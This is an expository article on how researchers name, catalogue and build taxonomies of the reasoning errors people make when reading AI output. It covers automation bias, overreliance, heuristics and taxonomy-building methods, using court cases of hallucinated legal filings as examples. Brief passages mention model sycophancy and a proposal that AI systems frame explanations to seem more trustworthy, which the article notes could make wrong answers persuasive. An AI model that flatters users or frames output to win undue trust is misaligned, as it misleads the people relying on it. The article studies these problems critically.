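# Taxonomies of the reasoning errors people make when interpreting machine outputs

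## What counts as a reasoning pitfall

People who read the output of AI systems often make certain mistakes, such as accepting a wrong answer because a machine produced it, or thinking they understand a system because they have read a tidy explanation of it. Psychologists, computer scientists and engineers have named and defined such errors and, in some cases, sorted them into taxonomies. Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychology of judgment in the 1970s and from research in the 1990s on pilots and their automated equipment.

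A recent court case shows the kind of event these names describe. In 2025 the Santa Fe lawyer Stephen Aarons used OpenAI's ChatGPT to summarise the trial of a client who was serving life for murder and whose appeal he had taken on. He gave it a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, and later told the court he had presumed it would generate "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Aarons said he had not understood how much AI can "hallucinate", or make up facts.

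Many others have made the same mistake. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases involving such AI errors. It held more than 1,300 entries by April 2026, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026), and 2,184 by 10 October, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026), which took the figure from the database's page. The database covers only people whom a court caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many lawyers checked a similar summary and discarded it.

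Several standard names fit what Aarons did. He may have given the summary extra weight because a machine produced it (automation bias), or because it had signs of authority that had no bearing on its truth, such as the format and diction of a legal document (authority bias). He may have believed ChatGPT was more reliable than it was (overtrust). Or he may have mistaken stylistic polish for reliability, a error that *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes in users. The paper also notes that people rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, in which case there may be no bias to name. Another lawyer, whose explanation appears in 404 Media's *18 lawyers caught using AI explain why they did it*, told a court that he had not checked his quotations by hand because he did not know that generative AI frequently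 fabricates sources. Lawyers facing sanctions have reasons to say this, but if it is true, his mistake was due more to missing information than to faulty reasoning.

Each of these accounts explains the lawyer's failure to check the summary, but they differ on what would have prevented it. A lawyer with automation bias would have checked the same summary if a junior colleague had written it. A lawyer swayed by polish would have trusted the colleague's version too, but might have doubted a clumsy, hedging one. A lawyer who lacked a fact would start checking once somebody supplied it. The reported facts of Aarons's case are not enough to determine which explanation applies.

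Loose definitions make the problem worse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. That definition covers a habit of leaving machine errors unchecked, whatever its cause. Under the narrower definition, a reader gives output extra weight because a machine produced it and neglects other information. This includes a claim about the cause that an experiment could show to be false. A catalogue is better off with the narrower definition, even though a single incident will rarely be enough to show whether it applies.

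### Heuristics, biases and the standard of correctness

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard of correct reasoning. A reader whose mistakes have no consistent direction is inaccurate but not biased. Psychologists call the standard normative. It defines the correct judgment, so without one no judgment can be classed as an error. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that often works but produces a bias where it does not fit.

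These ideas took their modern form in the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) compares judging a probability with judging a distance. Near objects look sharper than far ones, so people use sharpness as a sign of nearness. The rule has some validity, but it leads people to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in very clear air. People judge probabilities with similar shortcuts, and the paper describes three: representativeness (judging whether something belongs to a class by how much it resembles the class), availability (judging how common something is by the instances that come to mind) and adjustment from an anchor (starting a numerical estimate from whatever value is at hand).

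One of their experiments shows how a normative standard lets researchers identify an error and work out its direction and size. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged the probability that each sketch described an engineer. Some were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a sketch equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. That factor does not depend on the make-up of the group, so for any given sketch the odds in the first condition should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the odds in the second. Participants gave essentially the same answers in both conditions. For a sketch written to contain no useful information, they put the probability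 at one half in both conditions, although they correctly answered 0.7 or 0.3 when given no sketch.

In a second problem, 95 students judged which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, would record more days in a year on which over 60 per cent of the babies were boys. Of these students, 53 said the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. Sampling theory predicts about 55 such days at the small hospital and about 25 at the large one, because the proportion of boys varies more in small samples.

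Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, suggest that this neglect of sample size may also affect how people interpret the output of machine learning, in particular the if-then rules that some programs extract from data. In their invented example, one rule predicts good ratings for English-language films released in 2006 and is right for 80 per cent of the films it covers. Another, for 2006 films by a particular director, is right for 90 per cent but rests on a tenth as many films. Someone who neglects sample size will overrate the second rule. This is a reasonable extrapolation from the hospital problem, but, as Kliegr and his colleagues acknowledge, the review applies findings from psychology without testing them on readers of such rules.

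The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has attacked the whole approach for decades. Gigerenzer (1991) credited it with making judgment under uncertainty a central topic of psychology, but argued that many of the supposed biases are not biases. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, objected to unnecessarily narrow norms of sound reasoning, and Gigerenzer (2001) called them "content-blind" because researchers tend to impose them without first analysing the problem in front of the participant. If a question asks for the probability of a single event without specifying the class of cases to compare it with, people will supply their own class, and their answer may be right for that class. He has also repeatedly objected that a heuristic as loosely described as "representativeness" can account for almost any answer after the fact, and so explains little.

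Gigerenzer's alternative is ecological rationality, which means specifying the process a person uses and then finding the environments in which it succeeds. He argues in *The rationality wars* that many so-called biases are functional in the real world. Gigerenzer (2018) calls the habit of spotting biases even where there are none the "bias bias".

In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position. They took his central empirical claim to be that the biases appear in judgments of probability but not in judgments of frequency ("how many out of 100?"), and they disputed it by pointing to large biases in frequency judgments too. Gigerenzer answered that they had misstated his claim. The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Tversky and Kahneman had written from the start that heuristics are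 generally useful, and Gigerenzer does not deny that a heuristic leads to errors in an environment it does not suit.

The second of those points may matter more for reading machine output. Fluency works rather like sharpness. A person who can write a detailed, orderly account of a trial has usually read the transcript, so a reader who takes detail as a sign of knowledge will mostly be right about human authors. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else. The same shortcut is therefore less reliable for machine output.

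The dispute over norms matters less where the standard is plain fact. No theory of rationality is needed to establish that Aarons's witnesses did not exist. The dispute returns when the question is whether he should have checked. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability *p*, an uncaught error does harm *L*, and a check that always finds the error takes effort *c*, measured on the same scale as *L*. Checking is then worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *c*. It is clearly worthwhile in a murder appeal, where *L* is enormous, but not for a film recommendation. A person who accepts every film recommendation unchecked will accept every bad one, which is total overreliance by the usual measure but sensible behaviour. A catalogue entry therefore has to state whether its standard applies to a single answer or to the policy of accepting such answers.

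### Whose error it is

The word "bias" also covers faults that have nothing to do with a reader. *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?* (Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues, 2025), a review of human–computer interaction (HCI) research, separates cognitive bias from algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors in computing systems that create unfair outcomes. An invented witness is likewise a machine error, and would have been one even if Aarons had caught it.

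Researchers can give language models the problems psychologists use to study people, and look for anchoring or framing effects in the answers. These tests measure the model, but they don't show whether a person who reads its answers will notice anything wrong. The taxonomies discussed here concern only the reader's reasoning.

In practice, machine and human errors interact. Models tend to agree with their users, a fault called sycophancy, and users make an error of their own when they too readily take that agreement as confirmation. Ibrahim and colleagues sort the influences on overreliance into characteristics of the model, the surrounding system and the user. A designer can often reduce a human error by changing the machine, but a description of the error still needs to state what the person saw, what they concluded and what they should have concluded.

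### Trust, reliance and two ways to fail

Research on automation supplies a second vocabulary, which distinguishes trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is acting on its output. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Trust and reliance do not always occur together. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, and an editor may distrust a chatbot's summary but use it because the deadline is in ten minutes. An observer who judged trust by behaviour alone could wrongly conclude that the operator distrusts the controller and that the editor overtrusts the chatbot.

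People can err by relying on automation too much or too little. Most later work uses Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) terms for these errors, "misuse" for overreliance and "disuse" for neglect or underuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

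According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the threshold neglected base rates. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of faults and sounds wrongly in 1 per cent of fault-free checks, and one check in a thousand involves a fault. In 100,000 checks it will sound 99 times for a real fault and 999 times when there is none. Operators who learn to ignore it are responding to its record. The designer made the mistake in probability, and it is much the same one that Tversky and Kahneman's participants made about engineers and lawyers. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for cases where managers and designers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. They add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which is a reason not to attribute every failure to the reader's reasoning.

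Misuse takes two forms. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, defines an error of commission as following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. In a simulated cockpit, a person makes this error by pressing a button on an automated aid's instruction while the gauges show that nothing is wrong. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it, such as missing a gauge in the red because no message appeared. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias leads to both errors when decision aids are imperfect, and later experiments have measured each.

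Aarons made an error of commission, because he used false testimony that he could have checked against the transcript. If ChatGPT had left a real witness out of the summary and he had built the appeal without that witness, he would have made an error of omission. A court would have found that error much harder to spot, and a database of sanctioned filings probably contains few like it.

### Lists, catalogues and taxonomies

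A list of biases only names them, while a catalogue also defines them but need not put them in order. A taxonomy sorts them into categories by a stated principle, such as the stage of reasoning at which the error occurs or the feature of the output that triggers it. The principle makes a taxonomy open to criticism, since another person can apply it to a new case and see whether they arrive at the same category.

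Boonprakong and colleagues cite a count of more than 180 documented forms of cognitive bias, but warn that not all of them have been empirically validated in peer-reviewed studies. They also mention an argument that most of these biases reduce to forms of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. If that is even roughly right, a long catalogue partly counts the same thing under different names. Kliegr and colleagues list only twenty phenomena in their review because they limit it to those related to properties of the rules under study, such as their length or the order of their conditions. They deliberately include some heuristics that are not themselves biases.

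How much this untidiness matters depends on who is using the taxonomy. Researchers want hypotheses, and they can test an unproven entry in a study. Interface designers want something they can change on the screen. Kliegr and colleagues suggest, for instance, that software report a rule as correct for 80 films out of 100 instead of giving a percentage. Designers can also misuse this knowledge, and Boonprakong and colleagues discuss "dark patterns", interfaces that exploit cognitive biases to steer people's decisions. Trainers need to know which errors instruction can reduce. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not overcome complacency towards automation, in experts or in novices.

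Regulators perhaps have the most at stake in getting the entries right, because a rule that puts a human reviewer between an AI system and a decision relies on the reviewer to catch the system's errors. Kahn and colleagues warn that automation bias can erode people's meaningful control of an AI system. To guard against this, regulators need to know which errors reviewers make, under what conditions, and how good the evidence is for each.

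## Setting a purpose and collecting candidate biases

Whoever builds a catalogue of biases has to settle its purpose before choosing which biases to include, because a regulator and an interface designer need different entries. The best-known procedure for this comes from information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computing. In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies. They found no stated method in 30 and judged that 24 had relied on intuition. They proposed a seven-step method instead.

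They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics. A dimension is like a question about every object, and its characteristics are the permitted answers. In symbols, *T* = {*D*ᵢ, *i* = 1, …, *n*}, where *D*ᵢ = {*C*ᵢⱼ, *j* = 1, …, *k*ᵢ} and *k*ᵢ ≥ 2. The characteristics in each dimension must be mutually exclusive (no object has two) and collectively exhaustive (no object has none). If the objects are biases, one dimension might be the direction of the error, with the characteristics "accepts wrong output" and "rejects right output". Anchoring can push a reader either way, so the builder would need a third characteristic.

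### From a purpose to a stopping point

The first step is to choose a meta-characteristic, the broad property from which all the taxonomy's characteristics must follow. This choice depends on the taxonomy's purpose, which depends on its users. In an example from Nickerson and colleagues, a taxonomy of computers would include processor speed and memory if buyers care about processing power, but the number of applications a computer can run at once if they care about what they can do with it. Researchers who skip this step risk recording every property they can think of and hoping for a pattern. In practice, Nickerson and colleagues sometimes identified the meta-characteristic only partway through, when they asked what their proposed characteristics had in common.

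The second step is to decide when to stop. A finished taxonomy must satisfy the definition above, and the method offers eight further objective conditions:

- The researchers have examined all the objects or a representative sample.
- They merged or split no objects in the last round.
- Every characteristic has at least one object.
- The last round added no dimensions or characteristics.
- The last round merged or split no dimensions or characteristics.
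- No dimension duplicates another.
- No characteristic duplicates another in the same dimension.
- No cell (a combination of characteristics) duplicates another.

The taxonomy should also meet five subjective conditions. It should be concise, with few enough dimensions to grasp (one suggested limit is seven plus or minus two), but robust, with enough to tell the objects apart. It should be comprehensive, with a place for every known object in its domain, and extendible, so that somebody can add a dimension later. Finally, it should be explanatory, helping people understand the objects without describing every detail. Researchers may choose among the objective conditions or add their own, and Nickerson and colleagues accept that different choices can lead to different taxonomies.

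The third step is to choose whether to start from cases or concepts. Researchers with plenty of examples but little understanding of the field should start from cases, and those with understanding but few examples should start from concepts. Those with both must use their judgment, and those with neither should study the field further before classifying anything.

Steps four to six depend on that choice. Researchers who start from cases take a sample of objects, look for characteristics that differ between them and follow from the meta-characteristic, and group these into dimensions. Those who start from concepts propose the dimensions and then look for objects that fit. In step seven, the researchers check the stopping conditions. If any condition fails, they go back to step three, where they can switch approach.

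Nickerson and colleagues tried the method on mobile phone applications, using the user's high-level interaction with the application as the meta-characteristic. In the first round, they examined voice calls, messaging and mobile television, and identified a temporal dimension (synchronous or asynchronous) and a communication dimension (information flows one way or both ways). Mobile television, for example, was synchronous and one-way. Because the round had added two dimensions, they had to do another round.

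Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann (2024) documented similar rounds for a taxonomy of reliance on AI. After consulting existing frameworks and reviews in the third round, they had 28 dimensions. In the fourth, they classified further experiments, ended with 18 dimensions, and declared their stopping conditions met. If they reached 18 by merging dimensions rather than deleting ten, they did not meet the condition that the last round merges none.

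The method has a more serious limitation when the objects are biases. A mobile phone application exists whether or not anybody classifies it, but listing a bias means claiming that people err in a particular direction, and that claim may be false. A taxonomy could meet every condition above even if half its entries described errors that no reader makes. Nickerson and colleagues hold that taxonomies have no truth value and should aim to be useful, and the only sufficient sign of usefulness they offer is that other people use the taxonomy. That test is too weak for a list of biases, because people can use one for years without checking whether any of the biases are real.

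### What builders report, and what they leave out

Many researchers who use the method report it poorly. In *An update for taxonomy designers*, Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2022) examined 164 taxonomy articles, 160 of which built a taxonomy. Of those 160 articles, 85 (53 per cent) stated a clear meta-characteristic, 64 (40 per cent) made the number of rounds clear, and 77 (48 per cent) gave their ending conditions. Only 35 (22 per cent) met all seven of the audit's requirements for reporting the process transparently. Of all 164 articles, only 56 (34 per cent) evaluated a taxonomy.

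Some articles may have used ending conditions without reporting them, so these figures measure reporting better than practice. On the other hand, 133 of the 160 articles came from a search for work that cites Nickerson and colleagues, so their authors at least knew of the method, and the wider literature may well be worse.

The evaluations were often light. Of these, 58 per cent illustrated the taxonomy with real-world objects, while 9 per cent used expert interviews. The earlier *Criteria as a Prelude for Guiding Taxonomy Evaluation* (Szopinski, Schoormann and Kundisch, 2020) found 201 articles that built a taxonomy and 63 that evaluated one. Usefulness was the most common criterion, with 34 articles, but half of those used the word without specifying who would find the taxonomy useful or for what.

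Kundisch and colleagues responded by extending the method to 18 steps. Builders first specify the phenomenon, the users and the purpose. When they choose their ending conditions, they also set an evaluation goal, such as helping users identify or classify a case. After building, they check the objective conditions to see whether the result is a taxonomy, and then the subjective ones to see whether anybody could apply it.

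Builders evaluate the taxonomy in steps 15 to 17. They choose a method, at least one criterion and a target value, carry out the evaluation, and decide whether they have met the goal. If they have not, they return to an earlier step and may reconsider who the users are. Kundisch and colleagues recommend using new objects where possible and recruiting people who took no part in the building. For a catalogue of reading errors, a team might require that nurses who have never seen it find the right entry for eight out of ten unfamiliar incidents. Because the team set that target in advance, it could not call the catalogue useful if the nurses found only six.

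### Where candidates come from

General lists of biases supply the most names for the least work. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, count over 200 identified biases, but complain that the same bias goes by different names and that nobody has a systematic way to cluster them. They consulted several lists, then dropped biases for which they found less convincing evidence or no meaningful example. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) starts from a pool of 239 biases, most of them from Wikipedia, and a cognitive psychologist confirmed that the pool was complete. Such a check can only cover biases that psychologists already know about, so it would miss an error peculiar to reading machine output that nobody has yet named.

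Deciding which biases are relevant also takes judgment. The software researchers excluded pareidolia, the tendency to see familiar shapes in meaningless patterns, because it arises in image recognition. That is reasonable for programmers, but a team working on machine-annotated X-rays might want to include it. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of people who judge whether statements are true, narrows 221 biases to 39 that might affect fact-checking. The scenarios for 23 of these came from existing literature, while the examples for the other 16, which had no fact-checking literature, reflect the researchers' own judgment.

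A systematic literature review starts from published studies, so each candidate bias should come with at least one paper, but the papers can be hard to find. When Boonprakong and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for "cognitive bias" and a few similar phrases, the main computing database returned only 31 records. They then searched full texts, which returned 483 records across five databases, and kept 127. Confirmation bias appeared most often, in 45 articles, but that is partly because "confirmation bias" was one of the search phrases.

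Reviews also draw on general lists of biases more than they appear to, and they cannot include errors that nobody has studied. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a review of biases in explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their output. The reviewers narrowed 285 papers to 37 and identified 53 biases. Where a paper did not name a bias, they supplied one from sources that included existing taxonomies and general knowledge. A taxonomy builder who treats all 53 as experimental findings will therefore sometimes be relying on a general list.

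Watching people work can reveal such errors. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes a field study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who watched ten developers at a startup for an hour each and interviewed 16 developers afterwards. They linked biases to about 70 per cent of "reversal actions", meaning work that a developer had to undo, redo or discard. An hour is too short to catch rare mistakes, and an observer has to infer why people act as they do. Reversals are also a poor guide to overreliance, because developers who accept a wrong suggestion won't reverse it if they never discover the error.

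Incident reports cover rare and serious failures that observers are unlikely to witness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, began with 3,754 records in two public repositories of AI incidents and kept 695 that involved a failure between an AI agent and the people around it. In a small comparison covering 30 distinct incidents, only six appeared in both repositories, so one repository would not have been enough. The researchers sorted the failures into 12 categories over more than sixteen rounds, merging categories that described the same breakdown from different positions and splitting those in which the user could have done different things. As a check, they screened 280 of the records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, none of which needed a new category.

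However, these categories describe events, because Wang and colleagues relied on observable evidence and did not infer mental states. For example, the consultancy Deloitte produced an A$440,000 report containing fabricated research and quotations, which were discovered only after publication. This case falls under "failure goes undetected". As with Aarons's brief, that category leaves open whether any bias was to blame.

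Wang and colleagues warn that public records may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and that they rarely include failures that organisations caught internally or that nobody noticed. Under-reliance is probably scarce in them too, since a doctor who ignores a correct recommendation seldom makes the news. A catalogue built from incidents alone would therefore be tilted towards over-reliance, whereas general lists at least include names for under-reliance.

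### Six names and two purposes

Suppose a hospital wants a short catalogue to help a clinician check a model's recommendation, and its first search has found six names of biases. The meta-characteristic could be the way a clinician misjudges one recommendation about one patient. The builder drops any name that does not concern such a misjudgment, and merges two names if the same check by the clinician would catch both errors. Now suppose a second team starts from the same names but wants to help a trainer prepare nurses to watch an automated patient monitor overnight. The monitor either sounds an alarm or stays silent.

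| Candidate | Clinician checking a recommendation | Trainer preparing nurses for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Keep | Keep |
| Automation complacency | Merge with automation bias | Keep as a separate entry |
| Algorithm aversion | Keep | Keep |
| Anchoring effect | Keep | Drop |
| Availability heuristic | Keep, reworded as an error | Drop |
| Curse of knowledge | Drop | Keep |

A clinician with automation bias gives the system's recommendation extra weight and neglects the patient's notes. A complacent clinician, who checks too little because the system has usually been right, also neglects the notes. Reading the notes before accepting the recommendation would catch both errors, so one entry is enough. But on the night ward, a nurse with automation bias acts on a false alarm without looking at the patient, while a complacent nurse stops looking in on patients because the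 monitor is silent. Scheduled rounds would help mainly with complacency, so the trainer needs two entries. A researcher would also want two, because a merged entry combines explanations that an experiment could separate.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes algorithm aversion as distrust of an algorithm that persists despite evidence that it performs better. It belongs in both catalogues because it leads people to reject correct output. The trainer's wording should exclude nurses who ignore a monitor that is nearly always wrong.

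A clinician who sees the model's risk estimate of 70 per cent may anchor on it and keep their own estimate too close. Writing down their estimate before looking at the model's would guard against this. This differs from reading the notes, so anchoring remains a separate entry. Anchoring doesn't apply to the night monitor, which gives no estimate.

The clinician's catalogue needs to state that the availability heuristic can lead a clinician to overrate a diagnosis because a recent case comes easily to mind, and so to reject a correct recommendation. The trainer can leave this heuristic out because the nurses call a doctor when something is wrong and do not make the diagnosis themselves. The curse of knowledge concerns what somebody else knows, so it is of little help to a clinician alone with a recommendation. But a trainer who knows the monitor well may forget that new nurses do not know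 what it fails to measure.

Both teams can be right, because a bias can be real even if a team drops its name for one purpose. Each team should record what it dropped and why, so that a later team with another purpose can restore an entry without repeating the search.

### Duplicates, heuristics and untested imports

Duplicates are the easiest fault to spot. Boonprakong and colleagues found 99 terms in their 127 papers and reduced them to 92 biases. "Default bias", "default option bias" and "default option effect" all referred to the same bias, and the papers used "automation bias" and "automation complacency" interchangeably. In 22 instances a paper gave no clear definition of the bias, which makes it hard to tell whether two names refer to one error.

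Builders can also merge biases that are distinct. The synonym table in the same review equates the fundamental attribution error (explaining other people's behaviour too much by their character) with the "attraction effect". In decision-making research, the attraction effect is normally another name for the decoy effect, in which a third option changes people's preference between two others. It is safest to compare the errors' definitions and the situations that trigger them before merging, because names don't reliably show whether two errors are the same.

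Listing heuristics as biases causes a different problem. Boonprakong and colleagues found that researchers use "bias", "effect" and "heuristic" interchangeably, so "availability bias" and "availability heuristic" appear as the same entry. If a catalogue lists the heuristic itself as the error, anyone who uses the catalogue will count sound judgments as mistakes. To fix this, the entry should state what the person reading the output gets wrong. If nobody can say what that is, the entry should be removed.

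The hardest fault to see is an entry taken from psychology without any test on machine output, because its respectable name and decades of citations make it look well supported. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reports that empirical research on cognitive biases in human–AI interaction is sparse, and that few studies have directly investigated how specific biases affect decisions made with AI. The figures from Boonprakong and colleagues are consistent with this. Of their 127 papers, 26 concerned human–AI interaction, and 11 of those investigated the effects of biases.

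Researchers may have tested a bias with AI, but not in the form a catalogue needs. In one experiment that Boonprakong and colleagues describe, users of an explainable AI system tended to make more errors if they had first learned of the system's strengths. This is evidence that people anchor on an impression of the system, but not that a clinician who sees a risk estimate of 70 per cent will stay too close to it. The hospital can still keep anchoring as a candidate, but it should record the population, kind of output and form of the bias that the evidence covers.

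## Choosing how to divide the biases

Anyone building a taxonomy has to decide what puts two biases in the same category. Existing catalogues sort biases by the feature of the output that triggers the error, the stage of the decision or the task in which it occurs, its role in explainable AI, its direction, or the mental shortcut that supposedly causes it. This choice can affect which biases a catalogue includes. Two of the catalogues have no entry for automation bias, and one of them sorts biases in a way that leaves no obvious place for it.

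### By what is on the screen

Kliegr and colleagues chose their twenty entries by going through seven properties of machine-learned if-then rules. These include a rule's length, the order of its conditions, the statistics printed beside it, and any conflict with other rules. For each entry, they describe a psychology experiment, explain how the effect might distort someone's reading of a rule, and suggest a remedy.

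One entry is the averaging heuristic. Some people estimate the probability that several things are all true by averaging the separate probabilities, when for independent events they should multiply them. Suppose each condition in a rule holds for 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others. A rule with two conditions then applies to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of cases, and a rule with three applies to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2 per cent. Someone who averages gets 80 per cent for both rules. Averaging also hides differences between rules of the same length. If a rule's two conditions hold for 100 per cent and 60 per cent of cases, the average is still 80 per cent, but the rule applies to only 60 per cent.

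These figures measure how many cases meet a rule's conditions, not how often its prediction is right. A longer rule may well be more accurate, since an extra condition can screen out exceptions. So a reader who averages will misjudge how widely a rule applies, but won't necessarily choose the worse rule. The evidence that people average comes from an experiment by Fantino and colleagues, in which a simple averaging model accounted for about 49 per cent of the variance in judgments of combined events. That is impressive for such a crude model, but it leaves about half the variance unexplained.

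Software usually prints two statistics beside a rule, confidence and support. Confidence is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the number of cases that meet the rule's conditions and match its prediction, and *b* is the number that meet the conditions but don't match the prediction. Support is *a*/*N*, where *N* is the number of cases in the data set. In a data set of 1,000 cases, a rule with 100 per cent confidence and 1 per cent support has been right ten times out of ten. A rule that is right only 74 per cent of the time in the long run would still get ten out of ten about one time in twenty, because 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. In a data set of 100,000 cases, the same percentages mean 1,000 correct predictions and no errors, which is much stronger evidence.

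Readers who see only the percentages cannot tell these situations apart. Kliegr and colleagues recommend replacing percentages with counts and using the support to calculate a margin of error for the confidence. They also point out that a rule can have deceptively high confidence by chance. Software that searches thousands of candidate rules is likely to find some that fit ten cases perfectly by luck.

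Any of three of the twenty biases listed would lead readers to overrate this rule. Base-rate neglect leads them to focus on its confidence and ignore its support. Insensitivity to sample size leads them to miss how few cases lie behind the percentage. Overconfidence, according to the research that Kliegr and colleagues cite, is strongest when the evidence is striking but thin. An experimenter who found that readers overrated the rule would not know which of the three was responsible.

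Other entries lead to opposite predictions. Information bias, the desire for more information even when it is irrelevant, should make people prefer a longer rule. The weak evidence effect, in which a weak argument for a conclusion makes people believe it less, should make a rule less convincing when a weak condition is added. The catalogue gives no way to predict which effect will be stronger for a rule with one strong condition and one weak one.

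Experiments with people who read such rules could settle this, and Kliegr and colleagues call them a critical next step. When they wrote in 2018, they had found no study that tested cognitive biases on machine learning results, apart from several user experiments of their own. They add that only limited applied research supports their remedies.

This kind of catalogue is most useful to somebody who can change the display. A programmer whose software prints many overlapping rules can look up repetition and find the reiteration effect, which makes people believe a statement more after seeing it several times. The suggested remedy is to remove redundant rules or group them. The catalogue omits automation bias because that bias depends on who or what produced the rule, which none of the seven properties covers. Authority bias is also missing, probably for the same reason. Anchoring has no entry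 either, although the primacy effect, the extra influence of whatever a reader sees first, is close to it.

### By what the reader is doing

*BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) divides biases by the stage at which they affect a person's decision: presentation, interpretation, value attribution, recall or decision. It selects four biases for each stage from a list of about 200, according to how much evidence supports them and how relevant they are to designing AI systems. The presentation stage, for example, contains the decoy effect, the framing effect, anchoring and the pseudocertainty effect (misjudging how certain an outcome is when a decision has several steps).

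Nothing in the evidence suggests that each stage should have the same number of biases. A limit of four per stage could exclude a well-supported bias from a crowded stage while admitting a weaker one to another. Automation bias and authority bias are missing, which is surprising in a catalogue for designers of AI systems. The paper is theoretical, so Gulati and colleagues did not test any of the twenty entries. They say it is unclear whether these biases occur when people interact with AI, and if so, how strongly and under what circumstances.

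Their purpose also differs from error prevention, because they want AI systems to understand human biases and sometimes use them. For the framing effect, for instance, they ask whether AI systems could learn to frame explanations so that people find them more trustworthy. Such framing could make a wrong explanation seem trustworthy as easily as a right one. Anyone using these entries in a training course would have to work out the harmful form of each bias, because the question attached to it may describe a benefit.

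*A Task-based Taxonomy of Cognitive Biases for Information Visualization* (Dimara, Franconeri and colleagues, 2020) is a much larger catalogue for designers of charts and other data visualizations. It sorts 154 biases by the task participants performed in the experiments that detected them. The largest category is recall, with 39 biases. Estimation and decision have 33 each, opinion reporting has 21, causal attribution 12, hypothesis assessment 11, and a residual category 5.

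They sorted biases by task because most earlier taxonomies sorted them by cause, and psychologists do not agree on the causes. Gulati and colleagues avoid causes for the same reason. Tasks are easier to establish because the original papers describe what participants had to do. Sorting by task also suits designers, who normally work out what their users will be doing before building anything. The designer of a hospital display can start with the estimation biases if clinicians will use it to estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate, or with the decision biases if they will use it to decide whether to move the patient to intensive care.

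Dimara and colleagues took their initial list of 176 biases from Wikipedia in November 2017. For each bias, they looked for one peer-reviewed paper that reported a test on people or described such a test in detail. They removed biases for which they found no paper, dealt with duplicates, and added three biases from the research literature. They did not examine the quality of the experiments, so a bias could stay on the list because of one poor experiment.

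One person labelled the tasks, and two others reviewed the labels until all three were satisfied. One person then grouped the labels into categories, and the other four authors revised the groups. This produced a consensus among colleagues, but it does not show whether people working independently from the same papers would have arrived at the same categories.

Choosing a single paper for each bias can also change what the entry means. For authority bias, the paper is Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Milgram measured whether people would follow orders, not whether they would believe a document because it looked official, which is the form of authority bias that might explain Aarons's trust in ChatGPT's summary. The source for automation bias, a study of automated decision aids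 by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, is much closer to the problem of reading machine output.

When Dimara and colleagues completed the catalogue in 2018, they marked only six of its 154 entries as having evidence from people reading visualisations: anchoring, conservatism (revising an estimate too little in the light of new information), the curse of knowledge, loss aversion, the mere-exposure effect and the attraction effect. For anchoring, they cite an experiment by Valdez and colleagues in which the first scatterplot participants saw influenced how they judged the separation of groups in later ones. In an experiment by Cho and colleagues, participants explored Twitter data with a visual tool, and an anchor affected their numerical answers only when it appeared as a numeral. The two experiments give different answers about whether a chart can anchor its readers.

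Two reasonable principles can put the same bias in different categories. In the attraction effect, for example, an inferior third option sways a choice between two others. Dimara and colleagues put it under decision because participants in the experiments had to choose between options. Gulati and colleagues call it the decoy effect and put it under presentation because it depends on which alternatives people see. The two groups' disagreement over hyperbolic discounting, the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later, is harder to justify. Dimara and colleagues treat it as a decision bias, while Gulati and colleagues put it under interpretation, even though someone can fully understand both rewards and still choose the earlier one.

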